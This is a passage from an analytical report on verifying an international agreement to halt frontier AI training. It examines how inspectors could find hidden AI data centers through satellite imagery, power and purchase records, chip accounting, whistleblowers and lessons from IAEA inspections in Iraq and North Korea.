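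An embargo might work on a country that can't make its own AI chips. Its hidden data centers would depend on smuggled chips, and the members' accounts could reveal that chips were missing. An embargo would only slow China down. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 with Chinese memory alone. That is about 1 percent of what it expects Nvidia to produce, but the chips made in one month could complete a run of 10^27 operations, the loosest proposed limit, within a year. Under Epoch AI's optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, annual output could reach 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents by 2030.

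As the draft notes, observers generally credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty with limiting the number of nuclear states, even though India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining it and North Korea did so after leaving. An agreement to halt frontier AI would be less able to tolerate such exceptions, because a single chip producer outside it could openly train the models that everyone else had given up. Members might know where that producer's data centers were and still have no inspection right or chip accounting that could stop them.

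## What a search without a lead can find

Inspectors get no lead from the accounts on chips that a government hid before the opening inventory or made in an undeclared fab. A broad-area search might find the data centers that use these chips, because a data center draws power, gives off heat and needs staff even if its chips were never counted.

All these signs get weaker as the site gets smaller, so the value of the search depends on how small a site it can find.

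### Cooling equipment and heat

Analysts of satellite images mostly look for cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents has to remove about 10 megawatts of heat, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. At this size, operators use cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The building can be as small as 2,000 square meters, and few buildings that small have such equipment. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones.

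A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers, long boxes that also sit on the roofs of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container. Its cooling units look like the ordinary air conditioners that 43 percent of US commercial buildings have.

Some large sites also lack the usual visible signs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. That many chips probably need more than 10 megawatts, and Amazon isn't trying to hide these buildings. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space.

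Searchers can also use a thermal camera to look for the heat itself. If a 10-megawatt site spread its heat evenly over a 2,000-square-meter roof, each square meter would give off 5 kilowatts, about five times what it receives from the midday sun. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal images taken from space, published one of a large data center in Rockdale, Texas, at a resolution of 3.5 meters. But that data center mines bitcoin, and its heat looks much like the heat from AI training. At the same resolution, the 12-meter container would be about three pixels long and less than one pixel wide.

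### Power, construction and purchases

A data center draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. Inspectors with access to electricity records could search for steady loads, but many other users also draw steady power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably too low because it misses some Chinese sites. The United States also has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, and smelters, paper mills and chemical plants run around the clock. At 1 megawatt, the candidates include large hospitals and cold-storage warehouses. At 100 kilowatts, the load of the shipping container, they include millions of American businesses.

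A violator could stay out of the electricity records by generating power on site, but the generators may be visible. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's first Colossus data center, which had permission for only 15. The case appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study of what outsiders can learn about large data centers from space.

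Construction is easier to see than operation. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, with pixels 10 meters across, show cleared land and new roofs. A data center usually takes 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so satellites can photograph the work many times. In April 2025, the builder of a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. An analyst looked at an image from earlier that month and saw that part of the foundation was still missing. But the analyst already knew where the site was, and a violator who moves chips into an existing factory doesn't need a construction site.

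Purchases can also reveal a project. C4ADS found restricted Nvidia chips in multimillion-dollar contracts that Chinese institutions had routed through companies without the usual credentials. Inspectors could similarly look for large orders of chillers, transformers and network switches. Where local governments publish permits, an application for backup generators may list their number and capacity. Few of these records would help find a very small site. A hundred H100s need only 13 servers, and manufacturers sell ready-made containers to put them in.

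Two other methods have narrower uses. Intelligence agencies could monitor network traffic, but the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the data center, and the operator can disconnect the site from the internet. Seismic sensors can pick up vibration from cooling machinery, even underground. But they have to be near the site, so Koopmanschap and Barten consider them a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search.

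### Detection from 100,000 chips down to 100

Koopmanschap and Barten combine these signals to estimate how well a search would find data centers of four sizes. The power figures below assume about 1 megawatt per 1,000 H100-equivalents.

| H100-equivalents at one site | Power | If nobody hides it | If the owner hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Detectable | Hard to hide, but inspectors can't rule it out |
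| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable, mainly by satellite | Inspectors can't rule it out |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Much harder to distinguish from other buildings | Harder still |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinctive sign from outside | No distinctive sign from outside |

The last column matters most for an agreement, since a violator would presumably try to hide the site, but it has the least evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten call concealment under-investigated and note that the public can't know how much intelligence agencies would find by combining all their methods.

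A violator has several ways to hide a 10-megawatt site. It could put the chips in a factory that already has cooling towers and a large steady load, so that neither would look unusual. It could put them underground and release the heat some distance away. The seabed is a comparatively unlikely hiding place, according to Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*

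Combining signals makes a data center harder to hide, because a disguised building that looks ordinary in satellite images may still draw a suspicious amount of power. But a host government can ban overflights and tell its power companies not to cooperate. Satellites are the main physical search method that works without the government's consent.

### Clymer's satellite classifier

The 10-megawatt boundary comes largely from one experiment. In 2025, Joshua Clymer built a program that classifies satellite images by whether they show a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

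This is weak evidence for a boundary at exactly 10 megawatts. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program might start to succeed anywhere in that range. The four misses also don't prove that the program can't find small sites, since a program that could find half of them would miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time.

The perfect score on large sites is also hard to interpret, because Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many the sample included. If there were 10, a program that misses one large site in five would still have an 11 percent chance of finding them all. Nobody had hidden these sites, so the result is little evidence that the program could find a data center disguised as a factory.

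False alarms could be a bigger problem than misses, and Koopmanschap and Barten give no rate for them. Suppose a country has 200,000 large buildings, one of which is a hidden data center, and the program wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Inspectors would then have about 2,000 false alarms to check. They could rule out many of these with sharper images or electricity records, but probably not all.

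A government could afford the images. The Federation of American Scientists gives commercial prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometers, so photographing the whole country once would cost around $140 million at the lowest price. Images sharp enough to show small chillers would cost more. Governments with their own satellites could avoid much of this expense.

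The Federation's report expresses doubt that even large data centers can be found this way without prior knowledge of their locations, because the buildings may look too generic. It describes automated detection as mostly conceptual. Clymer's program suggests that automation can work on ordinary large sites, but nobody has shown publicly that it works across a whole country.

### What Epoch AI's survey found

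Epoch AI runs the largest public effort to locate AI data centers. It says it now covers 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. The average site has about 157 megawatts, far above the 10-megawatt boundary. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that these sites held 46 percent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent.

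Researchers usually begin with a lead, such as a news story, a company announcement or an entry in another database. They then search satellite images for a combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county and recognized buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. A search without a lead would have to cover more than 3,000 American counties.

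People searching for data centers sometimes find one by accident. A search for part of a Meta data center in New Albany, Ohio, also turned up others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. These were in a business park with several data centers, where a search is more likely to succeed than in a randomly chosen place.

Once they have found a site, the researchers estimate its power from the number and size of its cooling units. At a Google data center in Omaha, they counted seven towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. But at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

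Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That is accurate enough to follow the industry, but too imprecise to detect extra chips at a declared site. If a site declared 100,000 chips and held 130,000, the excess could easily fall within the margin of error.

Sources disagree about what an earlier coverage figure, 15 percent, measures. TechSpot reported that obscure, hidden sites accounted for about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten give 15 percent as the share that Epoch AI had found. Epoch AI's announcement supports them: its first 13 sites, all in the United States, held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. But Koopmanschap and Barten apply the percentage to a later total of 20.2 million, of which 2.5 million is about 12 percent.

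The other 85 percent wasn't really hidden, because Epoch AI had chosen to start with large American sites and still mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. The rise to 46 percent also doesn't show that a search can find sites whose owners conceal them. Epoch AI acknowledges that some sites are too obscure to appear in any source it checks, and that many sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing.

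### People who know about the project

People can report a data center even if it looks like any other building. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and interviews to be effective, partly because both have strong precedent and partly because people can reveal what a project is doing as well as where it is. An engineer who works in a 10-megawatt building may know whether a forbidden model is being trained there, which a satellite image can't show.

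Inspectors could interview AI researchers, data center technicians and suppliers even when they don't suspect anyone in particular. They could also look for specialists who have left their jobs and have no obvious new employer. A whistleblower program needs a safe way for informants to contact someone outside the country, and probably protection for their families. Without these, a government could deter most people from talking.

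The chance of a report grows with the number of people who know:

*chance that at least one person talks = 1 − (1 − chance per person)^(number of people)*

If each person independently has a 1 percent chance of talking in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 99 percent with 500 people, 39 percent with 50, and 5 percent with 5. Small sites therefore have an advantage here too, but a hundred small sites run by one organization may together need as many people as one large site.

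Real people don't decide independently whether to leak a secret. A government can choose loyal staff, threaten all of them, and tell each worker only what the job requires. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed nearly 129,000 people, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* Many of them didn't know what they were making. Families arrived under code names at Los Alamos, the project's New Mexico town, which appeared on no maps. Spies inside the project still passed the secret to the Soviet Union.

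*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that human sources will become more valuable because AI will make technical spying cheap and flood agencies with disinformation and noise. But false tips are easy to produce, and inspectors would need physical evidence before they could accuse a government.

### How soon an intelligence agency might notice

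A search that finds a site only after the forbidden model is finished comes too late to prevent the violation. The parties to an agreement would therefore need to know how long a secret national project could stay hidden, and whether someone would eventually find it.

The most detailed recent work comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios about advanced AI. Its *AI 2040* recommends a plan in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040*'s supplement on covert projects estimates how much computing China could set aside, starting a year before the agreement, without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. A comment on the group's *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the estimate as 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with 80 percent confidence.

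This assumes that China runs the diversion competently and the United States competently carries out the plan's policies. If the world's stock is now about 50 million H100-equivalents, the range is 50,000 to 700,000. The scenario takes place later, when the stock is larger, and the same comment gives a median of 1.5 million for the secret project. A reply from the project's side adds that this figure doesn't allow for the chance of detection.

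According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the plan assumes that about 99 percent of AI computing capacity sits in large data centers that governments could declare, and claims that a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the declared ones. If so, late detection would be less dangerous under the plan, which lets declared projects continue, than under a complete halt. The AI Futures Project says its team disagreed about covert projects and remains quite uncertain.

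All of these figures concern how much computing a violator could get, so they don't show how long it would take to detect one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists as open questions the risk of secret AI projects and how governments could detect them. Known cases are only a rough guide. The Super Micro scheme ran for almost two and a half years before prosecutors brought charges, and China's prototype lithography machine became public only after engineers had finished it. Intelligence agencies may have known about either one earlier.

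Preparing for a training run gives an agency more time to discover a hidden project than the run itself does. Suppose the agency has a 5 percent chance of discovering the project in any month, a figure invented for illustration. A 29-day run alone would go undetected 95 percent of the time. If the violator first spent six months converting an old factory, the whole project would go undetected 70 percent of the time. If it instead spent two years building a data center, that would fall to 28 percent. The true monthly chance would probably vary and be highest during heavy construction.

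### One building or a hundred

Suppose 100,000 H100s are missing and the violator puts them all in one building. The building would draw about 100 megawatts and need a lot of cooling equipment. Few buildings in any country fit that description, so inspectors would have a manageable list of candidates, and they would find all the missing chips if they found the right building.

Suppose the violator instead puts 1,000 chips in each of a hundred buildings. Together the buildings still draw 100 megawatts, but each draws only 1 megawatt and could pass for a hospital or a cold-storage warehouse. The violator could still train one model across them, with some loss of efficiency. Scher and Thiergart consider a similar split, 20 sites with 5,000 chips each, and judge that a government could easily afford this arrangement even if it made training 30 percent more expensive.

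Checking chips against the accounts works equally well whether the missing chips are at one site or spread across many. If 10 percent of the country's million registered chips are missing, a random check of 29 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip. Accounts limit the total number of chips that can disappear unnoticed, while a search limits how many can be hidden at any one site.

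The hundred buildings give inspectors more chances to find something. If each has a 1 percent chance of discovery and the chances are independent, inspectors have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one, which would be enough to expose the violation. But on average they would find only one, so nearly all the chips could keep running. And if the violator used the same disguise everywhere, inspectors fooled by one building would probably be fooled by all of them.

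Random visits would work better against the hundred buildings than against a single one. If inspectors had a list of 20,000 candidates that included all hundred, about 600 visits would give them a 95 percent chance of entering at least one of the hundred. With a million candidates, they would need about 30,000 visits. The host government would also have to let them into hospitals and warehouses that they had no specific reason to suspect.

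If the missing chips were never on the register, the accounts put no upper bound on how many there could be, and inspectors must rely on the search alone. Suppose the search reliably finds every site above 10,000 H100-equivalents, which is optimistic if the owner is hiding them. A site just under that size could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 290 days, which is ten times the limit in one current proposal and a hundred times the limit in the strictest. Ten such sites could together reach 10^27, the most permissive limit, in the same time. A broad-area search could rule out a single enormous data center, but it couldn't enforce any of the proposed limits without information from the accounts or informants.

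The boundary in megawatts also allows more computing each year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If a violator could keep getting the newest chips, a 10-megawatt site that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today would hold about 41,000 after three years, and it would look the same from overhead.

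## From a discrepancy to a hidden site

A search is much easier when inspectors know what they are looking for. Suppose a company's account lists 12,000 H100s and inspectors find only 10,800. They then know that 1,200 chips are missing and which company last reported holding them. They also know roughly when the chips left, because it must have been after the last check that found them in place.

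Inspectors still don't know where the missing chips are, or whether they exist. A technician may have scrapped them without telling whoever keeps the register, which would leave the same gap in the accounts as moving them to a hidden data center. Weapons inspectors have dealt with this kind of ambiguity for decades, and have learned that accounts without a gap can also be misleading.

### Iraq before 1991: balanced accounts and a secret program

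Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared nuclear material, and Iraq left that material where it was. Meanwhile, Iraq was building secret facilities to make material for bombs, and the inspections missed them.

After the international backlash to its 1990 invasion of Kuwait, Iraq did plan to take uranium from an inspected reactor. According to Baker, it dropped the plan when coalition bombing happened to destroy equipment it needed. The uranium accounts might have exposed such a theft, but they couldn't have revealed the secret facilities.

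Hans Blix, who headed the IAEA in 1991, recalled in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* (Blix, 2003) that several of that year's inspections were based on one government's information and helped uncover important parts of the program.

For chips, the lesson applies mainly to countries that make their own or that hid some before the opening inventory. Balanced accounts would be stronger evidence in a country that buys all its AI chips from foreign makers.

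### North Korea in 1992: a discrepancy and a refusal

North Korea accepted full IAEA inspections in April 1992 and declared its nuclear material the next month. It said it had extracted plutonium from spent reactor fuel only once, in 1990. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the liquid waste from the process. If both came from one batch of fuel, their compositions should have matched each other and the declared history of that fuel. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), they matched neither.

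The IAEA noted at the time that mistakes in declarations are common and that closer investigation usually clears them up. In North Korea, the agency resolved some minor inconsistencies but not the major ones. In January 1993 it told the North Korean government that it couldn't rule out additional plutonium, and that the amount could be "grams or kilograms". A few grams might come from a laboratory experiment, but eight kilograms is enough for a bomb.

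Inspectors wanted to see two sites that seemed to be connected with nuclear waste. They had briefly visited one of them in September 1992 and found what looked like a one-story building under military control. Later information indicated that it had a level below ground. North Korea refused to let them return and take samples, arguing that the sites were military and that the IAEA had relied on information from a third party. The IAEA replied that its own samples had already cast doubt on North Korea's declaration, so it couldn't ignore what it knew about the sites.

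In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection, which its agreements allow when a state's information is inadequate. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On April 1 the IAEA's board found the country in non-compliance and reported it to the UN Security Council. Because North Korea had denied access, inspectors couldn't verify its declaration, and that was enough for the board to act without proving that the country had hidden plutonium.

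The finding didn't settle how much plutonium there was. In May 1994 North Korea unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that kept inspectors from working out its history, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. An agreement with the United States that October froze the program, and inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze, but they never verified the original declaration. North Korea expelled them in December 2002 and announced its first nuclear test in October 2006.

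Inspectors would know how many recorded chips were missing, which is more precise than "grams or kilograms" of plutonium. But unlike with plutonium, they couldn't learn about hidden chips by examining the declared ones. Evidence that a declaration left chips out would have to come from elsewhere, such as a memory maker's sales records.

Chip inspectors would also have less time. The IAEA's board made its finding about nine months after inspectors noticed the mismatch. In nine months, 1,000 hidden H100s could complete nine training runs of 10^24 operations each.

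### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA rarely used its power to request special inspections like the one North Korea refused. Baker explains that the agency was expected to have credible evidence of a violation before it requested one, so a request amounted to an accusation. It didn't request one in Syria even after Israel had bombed a suspected reactor there.

The Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that followed the failure in Iraq, gave inspectors wider powers that they could use without making an accusation. States that adopt it must declare their uranium mines, factories that make centrifuges, some nuclear research, and every building on the site of a declared plant, as well as their stocks of nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places with 24 hours' notice.

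They can also ask to visit almost any other place in the country, though at first only to take environmental samples, for example by wiping surfaces for traces of uranium. If the samples don't answer the question, inspectors may look around and take measurements. A government that says it can't let them in must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them in another way, such as by giving them access to an adjacent location.

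An AI agreement could copy much of this. Parties could declare chipmaking machines and stocks of high-bandwidth memory as well as finished chips. They could also accept visits to undeclared buildings as a normal part of verification.

Environmental sampling is harder to copy, since AI chips leave no trace comparable to uranium particles. A thousand H100s fit in 125 servers, which a crew with a few trucks could probably remove in a day. Inspectors would find power lines and cooling pipes, which an ordinary data center would also leave behind.

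Challenge inspections for chips would therefore need very short notice, or inspectors would have to watch the exits as soon as they announced a visit. START I, a US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, allowed inspectors to watch exits this way in some inspections.

The Additional Protocol has a good record so far, but few states have tested it. Baker found no known case of a state building or running a secret plant for nuclear fuel while the protocol was in force there. In Iran, inspectors used it to take samples at three suspected sites and found uranium particles that the government struggled to explain. But the protocol is voluntary, and checking that a state has declared everything is slow. For 2021, the IAEA reported that it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with the protocol had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

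### Tips from intelligence agencies

The right to enter almost any building is useful only if inspectors know which one to enter. Baker found that the IAEA had investigated undeclared nuclear facilities in only four countries. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it relied on intelligence agencies to learn where to look, and in Iraq it was using special powers from the Security Council. The IAEA's routine procedures weren't the main reason it knew where to look in any of the four.

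The tips didn't always come early. Western agencies told the IAEA about Syria's reactor only after Israel had destroyed it. Iran declared one of its enrichment plants, but reportedly only after learning that Western agencies had found it.

Inspectors in North Korea needed both the samples, which showed that something was wrong with the declaration, and American intelligence, which pointed to the two sites. A chip register could reveal a discrepancy as the samples did. If an agency reported a hidden data center with about 1,200 H100s, and a nearby company's account was 1,200 short, the tip would be much harder to dismiss.

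Inspectors can make a tip credible to other governments. An intelligence agency is unlikely to reveal its sources, and the accused state can call the agency's evidence fake. Inspectors can visit the site and compare what the state tells them with other records. When the IAEA asked Syria about a suspicious purchase, Syria said the material was for shielding radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration.

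Tips can also be wrong. Blix, by then in charge of a new round of UN inspections in Iraq, reported that one tip had led to documents on uranium enrichment in a private home, but others had led to sites with nothing forbidden. Even so, he said in March 2003 that he would rather have twice as much good information about sites than twice as many inspectors, according to a CNN transcript (2003).

An AI agreement between the United States and China would depend on tips from rivals, since each side's agencies would mostly be watching the other. The UN had a similar problem in Iraq, where many people thought the first inspection commission was under American influence. Under its successor, UNMOVIC, governments could give intelligence to one small office but got none in return, according to UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006).

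### Iraq from 1991 to 2003: gaps without hidden stockpiles

After the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. A UN commission, UNSCOM, was to supervise their destruction. But in the summer of 1991 Iraq destroyed many of them on its own, and later said it had destroyed most of the records too.

According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, UNSCOM couldn't account for about 550 munitions filled with mustard gas and 16,000 empty ones, mainly because of this unsupervised destruction.

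Inspectors had good reason to be suspicious. Iraq hid its biological weapons program until 1995. It also claimed to have done only laboratory research on the nerve agent VX, then admitted to making 3.9 tons after UNSCOM found evidence of a larger effort. UNSCOM (1999) told the Security Council that it had to revise earlier favorable conclusions, most of which had accepted Iraq's declarations at face value.

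UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM, began inspections in November 2002. Its *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) sorted about 100 open questions into 29 groups. In February 2003 Blix told the Security Council that one document suggested about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. He warned against concluding that the agent existed, but said it was possible. Many intelligence agencies were already convinced that Iraq still had forbidden weapons.

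A US-led coalition invaded in March. Neither the coalition nor the Iraq Survey Group, which searched afterward, found stockpiles of chemical weapons. UNMOVIC concluded in 2006 that Iraq had apparently declared the vast majority of the chemical weapons it still had in 1991, and that inspectors had supervised their destruction. Some uncertainty remained about what Iraq had destroyed without supervision and about several hundred munitions it said it had lost.

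This history is a warning about the strong form of the claim for chip tracking, under which an owner who can't produce missing chips is held responsible for a breach. Iraq couldn't produce weapons it had already destroyed. It gave inspectors the names of 83 people who had helped destroy the chemicals and proposed technical ways to measure what it had poured into the ground, but UNMOVIC's experts doubted that these measurements would work. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* calls proving a negative "a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections".

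Chips are easier to account for than liquid poured into the ground, because an owner can keep a dead chip until an inspector has read its number. But there are so many chips that even rare lapses would matter. If owners scrapped 5 percent of 20 million chips each year and couldn't prove what happened to one in a hundred of those, another 10,000 chips would go missing annually for innocent reasons. Baker proposes supervised destruction, which would prevent most of these losses.

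### Following up on missing chips

Inspectors would first check the simplest explanations for the 1,200 missing H100s. Baker and colleagues recommend starting by asking the party for clarification, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts from all sides. The company might produce a repair receipt for 300 chips and a sales contract for another 200. Inspectors would then check that the repair shop and the buyer have the chips.

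That would leave 700. Inspectors could compare the company's records with those of its shippers, customs offices and banks. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests combining customs and financial data in this way, but warns that a violator could use shell companies to hide purchases. If a trucking firm had billed the company for a delivery missing from the company's own books, inspectors would have a lead.

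Inspectors would also interview the people who had handled the chips. Iraq coached its scientists before interviews, but UNMOVIC found that their accounts still contradicted one another in ways that suggested where to look next. Blix thought interviews were most credible with no official present and no tape recorder, but few Iraqis agreed to those terms. Inspectors in Iraq also learned from ordinary objects. In 1992, they found a diagram of secret weapons projects on an office wall, and in 1995 a telephone directory helped them work out how Iraq's military industries were organized.

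Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors check more chips, sites and employees around a suspected problem than would be practical everywhere. If the company runs six other data centers, inspectors might count every chip in all of them. They could find the 700 missing chips in the wrong building, or learn that more are missing.

If the chips still don't turn up, inspectors can use what they already know to direct a search. At about 1 megawatt per 1,000 H100s, the 700 chips would need roughly 0.7 megawatts, but far too many buildings draw that much to search them all. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 20,000 in the country. If 300 of them began drawing more power after the chips disappeared, and 15 of those have some connection to the company or its trucking firm, inspectors can start with those 15. A broad-area search would have no date or company to narrow the list. A violator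 who expected a directed search could wait before switching the chips on, or split them up.

Satellite images and supplier records might rule out some of the 15 sites. Inspectors could then demand challenge inspections of the rest, preferably all on the same day.

Baker and colleagues would reserve stronger measures for serious cases. One is a precautionary pause, in which a party switches off some or all of its AI data centers during the investigation. This would stop a violation at a declared site, but a hidden data center could keep running. They also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous findings, so that a government can't escape punishment for a large violation by splitting it into many ambiguous ones.

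### When a government refuses

A government might refuse a challenge inspection to protect military secrets. According to the 1993 report, the IAEA tried to address this concern in North Korea by saying it had no interest in non-nuclear military activities and offering to discuss arrangements that would protect secrets without making the inspection less effective. For chips, inspectors could agree to look only at server rooms, or to use equipment that the host has examined.

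If the government still refuses, the other parties have to decide how to treat the refusal. Baker and colleagues note that the parties could presume a violation, as in nuclear verification, or make refusal itself a breach of the agreement. Iraq's history is a reason to prefer the second option. Iraq blocked or delayed many inspections, partly to protect its leaders' security and partly because it feared spying. Some of its refusals did hide forbidden work, but they weren't proof of the stockpiles many governments expected to find. If refusal is itself a breach, the parties can penalize it without claiming to know what is in the building.

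The penalty also needs support from powerful governments. The Security Council called on North Korea to comply in May 1993 and March 1994, without success. UNMOVIC concluded that inspections depend on unity among the council's permanent members, and that the inspected country is likely to exploit any division. The United States and China are both permanent members, so either could veto action against itself. Each might have to threaten to leave the agreement and resume its own AI development, which is a drastic response to 700 missing chips.

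### How much assurance clean results give

Suppose inspectors think there is a 10 percent chance that a country has a hidden cluster of AI chips. Suppose the accounts would reveal such a cluster 80 percent of the time, a search would find it 70 percent of the time, and an honest country would always pass both checks. These figures are invented for illustration, and 70 percent is high for a search if the owner hides the site well.

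*chance after a clean result = (prior chance × share missed) / (prior chance × share missed + chance of no cluster)*

If the accounts show no discrepancy, the chance of a hidden cluster falls to (0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9), or about 2.2 percent. If an independent search also finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.7 percent, because 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 percent, of hidden clusters would escape both checks.

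If the chips for a hidden data center would have come from an undeclared fab, only the search provides evidence of whether the site exists, and a search that finds nothing leaves about a 3.2 percent chance that it does.

| Evidence | Remaining chance of a hidden cluster |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Clean accounts | 2.2% |
| Clean accounts and a clean search | 0.7% |
| Clean accounts, if the chips came from an undeclared fab | 10% |
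| Clean accounts and a clean search, if the chips came from an undeclared fab | 3.2% |

In practice, inspectors wouldn't know where a violator had got its chips. Suppose half of all hidden clusters would use recorded chips and half unrecorded ones. If the accounts were clean, the chance of a hidden cluster would be about 6 percent, and five-sixths of that would come from clusters using unrecorded chips. Inspectors with clean accounts should therefore put most of their remaining effort into looking for secret fabs and chip stocks hidden before the opening inventory.

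The same reasoning shows how strongly a discrepancy suggests a hidden cluster. If 5 percent of honest countries would also have a gap in their accounts, finding one raises the chance of a hidden cluster from 10 percent to 64 percent. If 80 percent of honest countries would have one, the chance stays at 10 percent, because 80 percent of violators would have one too. Iraq's gaps were also weak evidence, because destroying weapons without supervision would have left gaps whether or not any weapons remained.

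A search that finds nothing should lower suspicion after a discrepancy too. If the discrepancy puts the chance of a hidden site at 64 percent, such a search would lower it to about 35 percent. The Project on Defense Alternatives argued similarly that more than 2,000 inspections in Iraq had found no hidden weapons stores, which should have increased confidence that there were none.

All the figures that combine accounts with a search assume that the two fail independently, but they might not. A small project needs few chips and little power, so it could escape both. A government could also corrupt both the officials who keep the accounts and the power company whose records guide the search. In the worst case, the search would find only clusters that the accounts would have revealed anyway, and a clean search would leave the chance of a hidden cluster at 2.2 percent. A whistleblower program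 that exposed only 30 percent of hidden clusters, but did so independently of the accounts, would bring that chance down to about 1.5 percent.
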